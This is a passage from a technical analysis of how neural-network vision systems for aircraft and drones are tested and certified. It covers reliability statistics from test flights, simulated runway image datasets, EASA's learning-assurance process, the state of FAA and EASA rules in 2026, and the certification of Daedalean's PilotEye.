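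Standards for drones use a risk ratio, the number of near-collisions with the avoidance system divided by the number without it. According to ASSURE, the standard for small drones sets this ratio at 0.3 for encounters with aircraft that transmit nothing, so the system has to prevent 70% of near-collisions. The ratio for loss of well clear is 0.5. ASSURE found that two pilots achieved broadly similar ratios in its simulations.

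The comparison is with two pilots because either can turn away. If each independently prevented half of the collisions, together they would prevent three-quarters. A small drone is nearly invisible from a cockpit, so it can't rely on the other pilot and must prevent three-quarters of collisions alone to match them.

### Drones that avoid traffic by themselves

Uncrewed aircraft were making automatic avoidance manoeuvres well before Daedalean's trials. The European Defence Agency (2015) reported flights in which a detect-and-avoid system called MIDCAS had full authority over a drone's flight controls. It combined transponder and ADS-B signals with cameras, infrared sensors and radar. The team needed results from earlier flight tests to get a permit for the automatic manoeuvre. Radar makes up for the camera's main weakness by measuring distance directly, but the combined system may be too heavy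 or use too much power for a light aircraft or a delivery drone.

Test methods have since improved. ASSURE's *A18 Final Report* (2021) describes seven rounds of flight tests with drone systems. The tests produced a systematic way to evaluate these systems, including procedures for encounters in which one aircraft climbs or descends into the other's path. The researchers contributed their results to the industry standard.

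Amazon's delivery drones are the best-known commercial example. In May 2024, Amazon announced that the FAA would let it fly them beyond the operator's sight using onboard detection equipment. It said it had flown a drone near real aeroplanes, helicopters and a hot-air balloon in front of FAA inspectors, and that the drone had steered away from each. Later that year, the FAA allowed such flights with a newer model, the MK30. The permission applies to Amazon's delivery operation, with its specific routes, low altitudes and procedures, and does not certify the detection software. A handful of successful demonstrations could not have established how often the software misses an aircraft.

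The MK30 has since had several accidents. In December 2024, two of the drones crashed at a test range in Oregon. Investigators connected the crashes with false height readings from the drones' lidar in light rain, which apparently caused the software to register a landing. These accidents are a warning about sensors and software updates, but they are unrelated to recognising traffic.

In October 2025, two more drones hit a construction crane in Arizona, minutes apart. This case is more relevant because the drones failed to avoid an obstacle, but it still reveals little about detecting aircraft. A crane is thin, stands still and has the ground behind it, while an aeroplane moves and is often seen against the sky. It is also unclear from the collisions alone whether the cameras missed the crane or another part of the system responded badly to it. The second collision is more informative because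 it shows that sending another drone with the same software into the same scene gave no protection.

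## How much flying can prove

The simplest argument from test flights counts landings and failures. Suppose a system fails on a fraction p of landings, independently each time. The chance of N landings in a row without a failure is (1 − p)^N. If that chance is below 5%, a clean record is good evidence that the true failure rate is lower than p. The boundary lies where

(1 − p)^N = 0.05,

which for all but the smallest N gives

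p ≈ 3 / N,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. This p is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate.

Thirty clean landings rule out only failure rates above about 10%. A system that failed on one landing in twelve would still have a 7% chance of completing all thirty. ATTOL made between a handful and about 25 automatic landings. Airbus has not said that all of them succeeded, but even if they did, the failure rate could still be as high as about 11% if there were 25 landings, or 45% if there were five.

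The same rule shows how much flying it would take to meet the probability targets.

| Target | Where it applies | Clean flight hours needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 hours | Major failure, light single-engine aircraft | 30,000 |
| 1 in 1 million hours | Catastrophic failure, light single-engine aircraft | 3 million |
| 1 in 1 billion hours | Catastrophic failure, airliner | 3 billion |

The first target is within reach. Ten training aircraft, each flying 1,000 hours a year, would take three years to fly the required hours. One aircraft flying day and night would need about 340,000 years to reach the last target.

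A single failure raises the bound from 3/N to 4.7/N, so the aircraft would have to fly over 50% more to support the same claim. Someone also has to notice the failures. In Florida, engineers discovered the wrong runway width only because they compared the guidance with GPS.

The rule assumes that the test flights are a fair sample of later service and that the software stays the same. Strictly, retraining the network resets the count to zero. The rule also assumes that the flights are independent, which is doubtful for the twenty approaches in Florida. They took place on one day at three neighbouring airports, so they are worth fewer than twenty independent trials.

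The same problem arises with conventional software. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli at NASA concluded that statistical methods cannot quantify the reliability of such software because the testing would take far too long. They extend the conclusion to fault-tolerant software, which relies on separately written versions failing independently. Reliability growth models, which extrapolate from the decline in failures as engineers fix faults, don't avoid the problem either. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, likewise finds that only relatively modest reliability claims have scientific justification. According to *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, the requirements for the most critical software are often near or beyond the limit of the state of the art.

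### Getting more evidence from each approach

A 90-second approach is one landing trial, but at six images a second the network could make an error on any of 540 images. Balduzzi and colleagues use this in their safety assessment of the VLS. They first bound the network's errors on single images, then simulate how those errors pass through the rest of the software to estimate the errors in the position a pilot would see.

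They considered two kinds of bound. The first is based on the network's structure and training, and would give some insight into why the network works on new images, but such bounds are still very weak. In one example they cite, the guaranteed accuracy was just over 5% for an image classifier that scored 65% in testing. They therefore illustrated the second kind, which ignores the inside of the network and relies on a large number of test images.

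The calculation uses normalised errors. Each error is divided by the standard deviation that the network stated for that image, so a 2° error with a stated uncertainty of 1° counts as 2. Suppose these errors follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and the developers test n independent images. The average error in the test then differs from the true long-run average by at most

√2 × σ × erf⁻¹(1 − δ) / √n,

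except with probability δ. The function erf⁻¹, the inverse of the error function, converts a probability into a distance from the middle of the normal curve. It grows slowly, so great confidence is cheap. Reducing δ from one in 20 to one in 100 million makes the bound only about three times wider.

Balduzzi and colleagues assume a million images and a σ of no more than 5. They set δ at about eight in a billion, so that the bounds for all six runway parameters hold together except with a probability of one in ten million. The inverse error function is then about 4.07, and the bound is

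1.414 × 5 × 4.07 / 1,000 ≈ 0.029.

If the network outputs an uncertainty of 1°, its average error is therefore known to within 0.029°. (The report's table labels these results in pixels and degrees, but they are multiples of the network's uncertainty and have no units.) At six images a second, a million images take about 46 hours of flight with a runway in view, or some 1,850 approaches, which is far less than three billion hours. Balduzzi and colleagues estimate that 20 professional annotators could label the images in about six weeks.

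The filter that smooths the position assumes that the network's errors average zero, but the results don't support this. The average normalised error in the horizontal position of the vanishing point was 0.28, with a margin of 0.029, and the ranges for three of the other five parameters also exclude zero. These offsets are small but steady, so smoothing doesn't remove them.

### An average is not a failure rate

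The bound applies to the average error, but a landing goes wrong because of an unusually large one. To estimate how likely large errors are, Balduzzi and colleagues assume that the errors are normally distributed. They also bound the spread of the errors, though less tightly. For the angle between the runway's sidelines, their bounds put the true standard deviation at 0.46 to 0.79 times the stated one, which would mean that the network overstated its uncertainty.

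If errors follow a normal distribution, very large ones are extremely rare. With a standard deviation of 1, an error beyond 5 in either direction occurs about once in 1.7 million images. If one image in 10,000 is different, perhaps because of glare across the threshold, and errors on such images are ten times as large, the average doesn't change and the overall standard deviation rises by only half a percent. But errors beyond 5 now occur about once in 16,000 images, a hundred times as often. A bound on the average and standard deviation would barely change.

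Balduzzi and colleagues checked the normal distribution against their data and found that it fitted well, with deviations "mostly in the extreme quantiles". Those quantiles contain the largest errors, which matter most for safety. A better test would count large errors directly, but the 3/N rule would then apply again, where N is the number of images instead of landings.

Their second step, the simulation, starts from an invented approach whose true positions are known. For each simulated frame, the software calculates the correct six parameters, adds a random error drawn from the measured distribution, and passes the result to the position calculation and the filter. This requires no camera images, so extra runs take almost no effort. Balduzzi and colleagues ran their straight and curved approaches 20 times each and say a complete analysis would use a very large number of approaches.

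Twenty runs without a large position error would rule out only error rates above 14% per run. A computer could easily simulate millions more, but they would all draw from the same assumed distribution. If that distribution has too few large errors, the simulated landings will too. Simulation spares the developer from flying billions of hours, but the developer then has to justify the distribution's shape for errors far larger than any that have been measured.

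### A million images that nobody collected

Balduzzi and colleagues did not create the million-image test set, because the system was still being designed and because of the time and money it would have taken. They used the validation images instead and assumed, "optimistically" in their words, that a million test images would give the same averages and spreads.

The six validation sets had about 2,000 images each, and one set was synthetic. Even if all 12,000 images counted as independent tests, the formula would give ±0.26 instead of ±0.029. The set most relevant to a pilot arriving somewhere new is the one for runways left out of training. At six images a second, its roughly 2,000 images amount to less than six minutes of flight.

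Validation images are also weaker evidence than test images. Developers repeatedly use validation results to choose between versions of a network, so the chosen version's score may be partly due to luck on those images. Durand and colleagues propose that a separate quality or certification team hold the final test set and that the developers never see it. Daedalean's procedure similarly sets some recordings aside, but nobody had labelled them for this project.

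A larger problem is that Balduzzi and colleagues removed one runway before calculating the averages and spreads. The errors on that runway were clearly biased, probably for lack of training data, and would have shifted the glide path in the simulation. They disclose the removal, which was reasonable for showing how the method works. But a safety claim would have to include that runway, because a pilot landing there would still get the biased guidance.

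The assumption that σ is below 5 also seems much less cautious on unfamiliar runways. In the pooled data, σ was between 0.5 and 0.75. Partway through training, only 22% of sideline-angle errors on runways left out of the training data were within one stated standard deviation, which implies a σ of about 3.6 if the errors are normally distributed around zero.

The problem also appeared on a familiar runway. At Brno, the network had trained on other approaches to the same runway, but on the approaches left out, only 23% of the errors in the vertical position of the vanishing point fell within one stated standard deviation. A different day or a slightly different path was evidently enough to make the network overconfident there.

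### Three seconds of the same mistake

The formula divides by the square root of n because independent errors tend to cancel, but the network's errors persist for about 3 seconds, or 18 images. Balduzzi and colleagues measured this with the integrated autocorrelation time,

τ = 1 + 2 × (ρ₁ + ρ₂ + ρ₃ + …),

where ρ₁ is the correlation between errors one image apart, ρ₂ between errors two images apart, and so on. If the errors are independent, τ is 1. If τ is 18, it takes 18 images to provide as much information about the average as one independent image would.

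Across the real training approaches, τ came to between 2.7 and 3.5 seconds for the five parameters they list. Balduzzi and colleagues did not put this into their bound, but the arithmetic is short:

- a million images are worth 1,000,000 / 18 ≈ 56,000 independent ones;
- the bound widens by √18 ≈ 4.2, from 0.029 to about 0.12.

Under the same assumptions, getting back to 0.029 would take about 830 hours of flight with a runway in view, or roughly 33,000 approaches. The annotators' work would not have to grow with the flight time, because they could label one image every three seconds and ignore the rest. A faster camera wouldn't help much. Balduzzi and colleagues note that at 30 images a second, collecting a million images would take only nine hours, but the images would be less diverse. Nine hours contain about 11,000 three-second intervals at any frame rate.

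On familiar runways, the bound can still hold after this correction, because the measured spread was about a seventh of the assumed maximum, which more than offsets a factor of 4.2. If three-second correlations were the only difficulty, a few dozen hours of well-chosen flying could determine the average error accurately.

But some errors last much longer. On one validation approach to Buochs, the correlation time for the inclination angle was 6 seconds. More importantly, the calculation subtracts the average error of each approach before computing correlations, which hides any error that stays constant from two miles out to the threshold. Yet unfamiliar runways produce this kind of error, including the one that Balduzzi and colleagues removed.

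For such errors, the number of runways counts, not the number of images. Suppose that the average error varies from one runway to another with a standard deviation of 0.3. The average over 14 runways is then uncertain by

0.3 / √14 ≈ 0.08,

whether the camera takes a thousand pictures of each runway or a million. The real images in the project came from 14 airports, most of which presumably supplied training images too. Even if the network had worked perfectly at 14 randomly chosen new airports, the zero-failure rule would allow it to fail at up to 19% of airports. Getting that figure below 1% would take about 300 new airports without a failure.

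Flying 25 approaches to one runway, as Daedalean did at Sebastian, is a good way to learn how the system behaves there. One approach to each of 25 runways would be much stronger evidence for a claim about runways in general, though the ferry flights between them would cost far more than extra circuits of the same airfield.

### Empty cells

A random sample of flights also leaves gaps, and no bound based on the sample applies to the network's behavior inside them. Dividing each of three position measurements into ten intervals gives 1,000 cells, and the VLS images fell in only about 70% of them. Most of the remaining cells were too dangerous to fly.

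The 70% coverage figure depends heavily on the size of the grid cells. A single large cell would give 100%, and coverage falls as the cells shrink. Also dividing heading, pitch and roll into ten intervals each would produce a million cells, and the project's roughly 200,000 real images could fill at most about a fifth of them. A cell counts as covered even if it holds only one image, whatever the weather or runway. The figure also combines training and validation images, so the share of cells used to test the network is probably lower.

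Some gaps in the data are harmless. The collection had few images with the sun more than 70° above the horizon, but Balduzzi and colleagues make a reasonable argument from optics that images look practically the same whether the sun is at 70° or directly overhead. That argument does not apply to images from an aircraft that is both steep and far to one side, because the runway's outline is then very different from the usual one.

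The effect of the gaps on a safety claim is easy to write down:

overall failure rate ≤ failure rate in the tested cells + share of flying in the untested cells.

If one approach in 1,000 enters an untested cell, test flights in the other cells alone cannot support a claimed failure rate below one in 1,000 approaches. To claim a lower rate, the developer needs either other evidence about the untested cells or narrower operating limits that exclude them. Narrower limits would leave a pilot who is far off course without guidance.

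Balduzzi and colleagues distinguish complete data, which cover the full operating limits, from representative data, which also contain conditions in the same proportions as in service. Their images cluster around glide angles of 3.5° to 4.5° and small sideways deviations, which they consider a strength because most real approaches look like that. This mixture is right for estimating an average error, but it includes few images from unusual positions. A developer can take extra images from those positions, provided that the final estimate weights them by how often the positions occur in service.

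### Filling the gaps with simulated images

Simulation is the obvious way to get images from positions too dangerous to fly. Daedalean's image generator builds three-dimensional scenes from survey flights or from aerial photographs and terrain data. It can place the camera anywhere, set the sun and the weather, and calculate the labels exactly. The project used about 30,000 such images. It also rotated the training images, changed their brightness and shifted the viewpoint slightly, which produced about 100 million images. These copies help in training but add almost no evidence, because each image has about 500 close variants.

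A simulator can also make rare failures easier to count. Durand and colleagues describe a method, by Moss and others, that searches within the operating limits for conditions in which failures are likely, then corrects for sampling those conditions more often than they occur. Suppose that severe glare affects one approach in 10,000 and the network fails on half of those. Ordinary simulation would need about 20,000 runs to find one failure. A tester who simulates 100 approaches with glare finds about 50 failures, and multiplying that fraction by the frequency of glare gives the overall rate of one in 20,000. The result depends on an accurate estimate of how often glare occurs, and the method can't find a hazard that nobody included in the simulator.

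All of this assumes that the network responds to a simulated runway as it would to a real one. Balduzzi and colleagues warn that synthetic images do not strictly come from the operating conditions, however realistic they look to a person. In their tests, partway through training, the median error in the sideline angle was 0.1° on held-out synthetic images and 0.4° on held-out real ones. Human labelling errors in the real images may account for part of this gap. Even so, a developer who tested mainly on synthetic images would have expected considerably better results than the network achieved on real ones.

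The public LARD collections let researchers study the problem outside a single company. In *LARD*, Ducoffe, Carrere and colleagues (2025) built the first version almost entirely from Google Earth. Its 14,433 training images show 32 runways, with about 450 images of each. They deliberately avoided taking thousands per runway because pictures of one runway from similar positions are not very independent. For testing on real scenes, they labelled 103 frames from landing videos by hand. If a detector found the runway in all 103, the 95% upper bound on its miss rate would still be about 3%, even treating frames from the same video as independent.

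In 2026, Bougacha and colleagues addressed the shortage of runways with LARD 2.0, a set of about 110,000 images of runways at 260 large airports, rendered by five programs: Google Earth, Bing Maps, ArcGIS, X-Plane and Microsoft's Flight Simulator. They kept half the airports for testing, so no runway appears in both halves. The set covers about 980 runways, so if a detector never failed on the test half, an upper bound of under 1% on its failure rate per runway is conceivable. However, the five programs render the same camera positions, so the images show fewer than 30,000 different views.

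To measure how well training transfers between image sources, Bougacha and colleagues trained eleven versions of a runway detector. Five were trained on images from one program each, five on images from all but one, and one on images from all five. The version trained on all five had the best average score across the test images. The one trained only on X-Plane did well on X-Plane images and poorly on every other source. The versions trained on ArcGIS or Bing Maps, which both lay flat satellite pictures over the terrain, did reasonably well on each other's images. Google Earth, which adds three-dimensional buildings to satellite pictures, was the best single source.

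The X-Plane result casts serious doubt on any claim that rests on one simulator, including most of the research on taxi guidance. A person sees the same runway in all five programs, but the network had learned something specific to X-Plane's textures or shapes, and tests inside X-Plane would never have revealed it. Training on images from mixed sources makes this less likely, because a quirk of one program doesn't help the network with images from another.

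In another experiment, Bougacha and colleagues tested detection of runways in a band just outside the operating limits. A detector trained only on runways within the limits found 4,632 of the 8,178 test runways in that band. After they added such runways to the training images, the retrained detector found 7,808. It scored lower at detecting only the runways within the limits, because it also reported many that the scoring rules counted as false. For landing guidance, conventional software could reject those detections by checking the aircraft's position, so training slightly beyond the limits looks worthwhile.

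LARD 2.0 is still easier than the real world. All its images show clear weather, and its developers excluded airports with poor satellite imagery and renderings with missing or badly degraded markings. These exclusions were necessary to get reliable labels, but real runways with worn paint stay in service. The test images came from the same five programs as the training images, so the experiment measured transfer between simulators, not from a simulator to a camera. It also covered only the box around the runway, whereas the most dangerous errors in the VLS arise later, when software calculates height from the runway's shape.

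Durand and colleagues say that flight tests should validate any simulator whose images count as evidence. One way is to fly an approach, render the same positions in the same light, and compare the network's errors on the two sets of images. If the errors agree across many runways, the simulator can reasonably replace the camera in similar conditions. The empty cells have no real flights to compare with, but a developer can fly as close to those conditions as a test pilot considers safe, check that the difference between real and simulated errors isn't growing, and extrapolate.

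## From test flights to a certificate

Developers cannot afford the number of flights needed to show that a network is safe enough, so regulators also want evidence about how they built it: which images they trained it on, how they tested it, and whether the aircraft's computer reproduces the results. EASA calls this learning assurance and developed much of the method in two projects with Daedalean.

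The first project ran from July 2019 to March 2020. It used landing guidance as its example and produced the W-shaped process. EASA called the resulting report a first major step in defining learning assurance. The second project used traffic detection and covered topics the first had left out, mainly how to move a trained network onto aircraft hardware, explain its output to people and include it in a safety assessment.

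According to EASA (2021), the first project showed that using neural networks in safety-critical applications is feasible. This judgement is about the method, since neither project certified anything. Cima and colleagues open the second report with a disclaimer that it should create no expectation of a future approval. Daedalean also had an interest in a method that suited its own products. However, Cima and colleagues write that the W-shaped process has worked in other aviation applications and that DEEL, a separate certification group, reached compatible findings.

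### The W-shaped process

Conventional development follows a V. Engineers work down from the aircraft's requirements to the code, then back up through tests of the code, the system and the aircraft. The W has an extra peak in the middle, where engineers test the trained network before they convert it for the aircraft. For a runway-guidance system, the steps would be:

1. Requirements. Engineers decide what the system must do and derive what the network must do, such as how accurately it must estimate the angle between the runway's sidelines. Existing standards for aircraft systems cover this step.
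2. Data management. They collect, label and process images, and divide them into sets for training, validation and final testing.
3. Learning process management. Before training starts, they choose the accuracy measures, the candidate network designs, the method of selecting between them, and the computers and software to use.
4. Training. They train the candidates, compare them on the validation images and repeat until they have one network.
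5. Learning process verification. They run that network on the test images, estimate how well it will perform on new ones, and pass any failures to the people assessing the system's safety.
6. Implementation. They convert the network to run on the aircraft's computer.
7. Verification of the converted network. They measure its running time and memory use, and check that it is still as accurate as before.
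8. Independent verification of data and learning. They check that the team used the data correctly throughout and that the data match the requirements.
9. Requirements verification. They test the complete system against its original requirements, again under existing standards.

Cima and colleagues call the first report's wording on the test images somewhat misleading and clarify that developers must not use those images for training or selection. They allow developers to try several networks on the test set, but only under careful control. Suppose ten networks each fail on 1% of images, and a developer tries them all on the same 1,000 images. If the networks make their mistakes independently, the best one will typically have a measured failure rate between 0.5% and 0.6% by luck alone. Reporting that figure would understate the network's true failure rate by almost half.

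Converting the network can also introduce errors. Training computers often store a network's numbers more precisely than an aircraft computer can process quickly, so engineers may round them. If the converted network could output only 256 evenly spaced sideline angles from 0° to 60°, rounding could shift each angle by up to 0.12°. For an aircraft 194 metres above a 30-metre-wide runway, that would change the computed height by up to about 2.6 metres. The effect of rounding millions of numbers inside the network is much harder to calculate, which is a good reason to repeat the accuracy tests after conversion.

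The choice of computer is another difficulty. The Florida prototype ran its networks on a graphics processor. In January 2024, Cima and colleagues added to their report a previously confidential appendix on the challenges of showing that such processors meet European guidance for airborne hardware.

Developers need flight tests at both the start and the end of the W, although its diagram has no box for them. Early flights supply images for training and testing. Flights at the end, with the finished equipment, test whether the camera, network, computer and display work together. The Florida approaches were mostly of the early kind, because there was no finished product to verify yet.

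### Objectives with no direct equivalent

The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (July 2024) places the traceability problem at the lowest level of the design, where learned numbers replace the detailed requirements that engineers would normally derive. The code that multiplies and adds these numbers is still ordinary software, and the FAA expects developers to treat it that way.

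In *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer compare the American and European approaches. They work for Leonardo Helicopters, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace, all potential applicants. The table combines their account with the FAA's.

| Conventional objective | Problem with a network | Proposed substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Trace each requirement to code | Individual numbers have no meaning that a person can read | Trace each network version to its data and training run |
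| Measure how much of the code the tests exercise | A single test can reach 100% | Test across the operating limits and put a bound on errors with new inputs |
| Analyse how each part can fail and with what effect | Engineers may be unable to identify the abnormal behaviour in advance | Stress-test the network, then test the system and the aircraft |
| Show that the code on the aircraft is correct | Training and flight computers can give different results | Document each conversion and show that it did not degrade the network |

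The hardest substitute to provide is the bound on errors with new inputs. EASA asks for a numerical bound in its guidance, and Bezzecchi and colleagues expect developers to combine extensive testing with theory. Balduzzi and colleagues had neither a strong theoretical bound nor the million test images that their practical bound assumed, so although developers now know what evidence they need, it is not much easier to produce.

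The FAA is also studying a more general scheme with NASA, called overarching properties. Developers would have to show, roughly, that they have specified the right behaviour (intent), that the system behaves as specified (correctness), and that anything else it does is harmless (innocuity). The FAA considers innocuity the largest challenge for AI. An example is the taxi network that lost the centreline when the aircraft's shadow entered the picture. Its developers had not specified any response to shadows, and tests without shadows would not have revealed one.

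EASA also wants developers to make a network's results understandable to engineers investigating a fault and to pilots using the system. The runway outline on the VLS display makes the result clear enough for a pilot, although it doesn't show how the network found the sidelines.

### EASA's levels, from assistance to acting alone

EASA sorts AI systems by how they relate to their human users. The definitions in the table come from EASA (2026), a paper for a September conference of aviation authorities. The examples are approximate.

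| Level | What the system does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information, with no direct user and no link to decisions | A network running silently during a test flight |
| 1 | Helps a person gather information, analyse it or decide | PilotEye; the VLS display |
| 2 | Decides or acts automatically under human oversight | Automatic taxiing with a supervising pilot |
| 3 | Operates with little or no human intervention in real time | Landing after the pilots become incapacitated |

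Bezzecchi and colleagues note that EASA divides each of Levels 1, 2 and 3 into A and B. EASA's first guidance, released for consultation in April 2021, covered only Level 1.

An application at a low level can still fail dangerously. A traffic display is Level 1, but Cima and colleagues class a silent failure as hazardous when another aircraft is on a collision course. EASA will initially accept only applications whose learned components are at design assurance level C or lower. On the FAA's scale for small aircraft, a hazardous failure calls for level C on a Cessna and level B on a commuter aircraft, so a traffic display could qualify on the Cessna but not on the commuter aircraft. Automatic landing would not qualify, because Balduzzi and colleagues assign it level A.

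Bezzecchi and colleagues explain that developers also cannot get around the limit merely by placing a network inside a larger conventional system, because EASA gives no reduction for that alone. This may be a problem for Dmitriev and colleagues' sign reader, which combined two level D networks to reach level C, although EASA might accept the argument that the two networks fail differently.

Bezzecchi and colleagues attribute EASA's caution to limited operating experience with machine learning and the lack of an agreed way to assure it. The FAA, for much the same reasons, wants to start with experimental aircraft, small drones and functions whose failure would be minor. It adds that heavy requirements on low-risk systems would stop companies from gaining the experience that regulators need. The industry association AIA, whose members would benefit, also argues for starting with lower-risk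 applications.

Starting with displays could eventually provide the flight hours that test programmes cannot. If 1,000 light aircraft carried the same display and each flew 300 hours a year, the fleet would log three million hours in ten years. Three million hours without a failure would be enough to support the light-aircraft target for catastrophic failures.

Flight hours would be useful only if someone recorded the network's mistakes. A pilot who glances at a misplaced outline and lands by eye has no reason to report it, and when the network misses a glider, the display shows nothing to report. EASA's requirement for data recording could therefore matter more than the number of aircraft. Updates are also a problem because the FAA requires a safety assessment of each new version.

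*FAA Issues First Artificial Intelligence Roadmap* (Weitering, 2024) reports that EASA anticipates fully autonomous airliners around 2050, while the FAA makes no predictions about timing. Durand and colleagues' summary of EASA's plans put full autonomy at 2035 or later, so EASA may have revised its roadmap.

### The rules in late 2026

By October 2026, neither agency had a finished set of rules for trained networks on aircraft.

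| Document | Latest step | Status |
|---|---|---|
| EASA's AI trustworthiness specifications, NPA 2025-07 | Published on 10 November 2025 | Proposal |
| EASA's concept paper, Issue 2 | Published in March 2024 | Guidance for Levels 1 and 2 |
| EASA's concept paper, Proposed Issue 03 | Comments closed on 12 August 2026 | Draft |
| ARP6983/ED-324, the industry standard | Missed its June 2026 publication target | Draft, due on 31 December 2026 |
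| The FAA's roadmap | Published in July 2024 | Plan, with no binding requirements |

EASA's November 2025 proposal responds to the European Union's AI Act, which sets general requirements for high-risk AI. EASA wants to turn these into detailed specifications for aviation that it can later extend to other areas. The agency planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply the general framework to the rules for each part of aviation (Bailey, 2025, *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation*). EASA's September 2026 conference paper lists the first proposal among the agency's recent work but not the second.

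The concept papers show developers what EASA expects in the meantime. The third issue, which EASA (2026) opened for comment in June, adds Level 3 and techniques such as reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. EASA can already approve individual products through special conditions, which are requirements it writes for a novel design. Bezzecchi and colleagues expected the first approvals by the end of 2025. The September conference paper mentions no approvals, though it may not list every one, and describes AI assistance for aircrew as something developers are exploring.

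The industry standard comes from a joint committee that the US-based engineering body SAE and its European counterpart EUROCAE set up in 2019. In SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to the FAA, committee members said the standard's first issue would cover only networks that developers train in advance on labelled examples and that stop learning before use. The first issue would go no higher than level C, so the committee, like EASA, has excluded automatic landing for now.

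The committee's first SAE ballot, which closed in April 2025, drew about 1,800 comments. Members then aimed to publish in June 2026, but in October EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still listed the standard as a draft. The worked examples, once due in the second quarter of 2026, are now planned for June 2027. A firm may therefore have to wait six months after publication to see how the committee would apply its own standard.

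The first issue of the standard leaves out human factors, which is a more serious gap. The argument for giving an advisory system a relatively mild failure class assumes that pilots will notice its mistakes, and the standard would not help a developer show that they do. A separate EUROCAE report on human factors is also due at the end of 2026. Existing cockpit rules cover displays and automation, and the FAA wants developers to use those rules unless AI introduces a new risk.

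Bezzecchi and colleagues describe EASA's approach as top-down and the FAA's as bottom-up. EASA writes general objectives first, while the FAA prefers to learn from individual projects through issue papers. In these documents, the FAA and an applicant agree on how to handle a question that existing guidance does not settle.

The agencies also use different language. EASA calls Level 2 "human-AI teaming". The FAA objects to describing AI as if it were a person because this can obscure who is responsible for its mistakes, and writes that AI cannot be a copilot. Luuk van Dijk had used the term "copilot" in TechRadar's *Daedalean* for Daedalean's planned suite of visual systems.

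The FAA planned to draft a policy statement and a memo on AI by the end of 2024, and to publish position papers on particular uses in early 2026. It gave no date for formal advisory circulars. The FAA's *Aircraft Certification Service (AIR) Draft Policy Open for Comment* page listed no drafts on 28 September 2026, but this doesn't show whether the agency met its dates, because a comment period could have closed earlier. In 2024 the FAA thought that agreed methods for highly critical trained systems might be possible in three to five years, or mid-2027 at the earliest.

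At least one project has agreed with the FAA on how to show compliance. Collins Aerospace developed a small neural network that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot, replacing a slower conventional algorithm. The function is level D because the pilot decides whether to follow the advice. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the FAA approved an issue paper setting out the compliance method.

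That is encouraging, but cruise advice is a much easier problem than vision. Collins can presumably run the conventional algorithm on as many inputs as it likes and compare the answers. No algorithm supplies the right answer for every photograph of a runway, so developers need people or position records to label the images. The FAA lists solving difficult equations, recognising features in an image and perceiving the surroundings as separate uses of AI to study. Collins's function belongs to the first category, and the flight-tested vision systems belong to the other two.

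### PilotEye's long certification

PilotEye has gone further through this process than any of the landing or taxi systems. In December 2021, Avidyne applied to the FAA for a supplemental type certificate, which approves a modification to an existing aircraft design. According to Future Transport News' *Behind the Scenes*, with text by Daedalean, EASA was to validate the approval at the same time.

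In October 2025, nearly four years later, certification was still under way. AOPA's *Daedalean PilotEye*, an article by the US pilots' association, reported that the product had passed two of four audits and that the third was due to start that summer. The FAA's software audits normally cover planning, development, verification and a final review, in that order. If PilotEye followed that sequence, the regulators had examined the plans and much of the development work, but not the completed verification, which is the stage where conventional methods suit neural networks least.

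Daedalean's chief executive, Bas Gouverneur, told AOPA that nobody had begun testing the new certification concepts in practice before this project. He also said that the FAA and EASA were watching each other's progress to stay aligned. AOPA wrote that no safety-critical AI had yet been certified in civil aviation. ACAS X, the latest collision-avoidance standard, is a partial precedent. The FAA cites it as using risk models developed through machine learning, but it starts with measurements of other aircraft, whereas PilotEye has to find them in an image.

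Gouverneur stressed that the network does not learn in flight and always gives the same output for the same input. This helps with certification, since engineers can reproduce a mistake and know that the version they tested is the one in the aircraft. It does not make the network's behavior predictable to a pilot, because the camera will almost never record exactly the same image twice, and nobody can know from the network's fixed weights alone what it will do with a new image.

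No approval appears to have followed by October 2026. Future Transport News' *Latest Daedalean News* reports only that the helicopter operator Helisul had selected PilotEye, although its headline says Helisul was the first in the world to "roll out" an AI-enhanced fleet. The announcement seems to date from early 2024. More than a year later, according to AOPA, Daedalean was still working to certify a helicopter version under another name. Helisul's selection is therefore evidence that Daedalean had a customer, and probably that a purchase was planned, but not that the FAA or EASA had certified the system.

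### Why it has taken so long

The obvious explanation is that the standards were not ready. When Avidyne applied, EASA had only draft guidance and the FAA had no roadmap. The industry standard is still unfinished. The FAA's research report *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), which covers work from 2021 to 2024, describes uncertainty about how to certify such systems with confidence. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation* reports that both agencies are still developing their guidance.

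A project can still proceed without a published standard. Collins agreed on a method with the FAA through an issue paper, and PilotEye passed two audits without one. But without a standard, a company cannot know in advance how much evidence will be enough. It may have to repeat expensive work if the regulators' expectations change, and PilotEye had to satisfy two regulators.

The evidence may also have been insufficient. The public report by Cima and colleagues gives no measured error rates. The misses in Leonardo's tests, up to one encounter in ten, would be hard to reconcile with a failure classified as hazardous.

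Even the published figures for detection range differ. Aerospace Testing International gave two miles for a Cessna 172, while van Dijk told TechRadar that the system could recognise a Cessna at three nautical miles, over 70% farther. He also conceded that it worked well only in good visual conditions. Regulators have presumably seen much better data, and neither agency has said that the evidence fell short.

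Hardware could also have caused part of the delay. Alongside PilotEye, Daedalean worked on its own device for running neural networks, the Daedalean Tensor Accelerator, which it presented at a trade conference in 2024. Such a device might avoid the problems with graphics processors, but it would give regulators another complex component to examine. Daedalean has not attributed the delay to the accelerator.

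Finally, Daedalean's priorities may have changed. Destinus, a Netherlands-based manufacturer of uncrewed aircraft for civil and military use, announced in August 2025 that it would buy the company. It completed the purchase on 5 January 2026 for 180 million Swiss francs, about $225 million (Destinus, 2026). Destinus's founder, Mikhail Kokorich, says the combined company will speed up work on autonomous systems for its interceptors, cruise missiles and drones while continuing to develop AI for civil aviation (ASDNews, *Destinus Completes Acquisition of Daedalean*, 2026).

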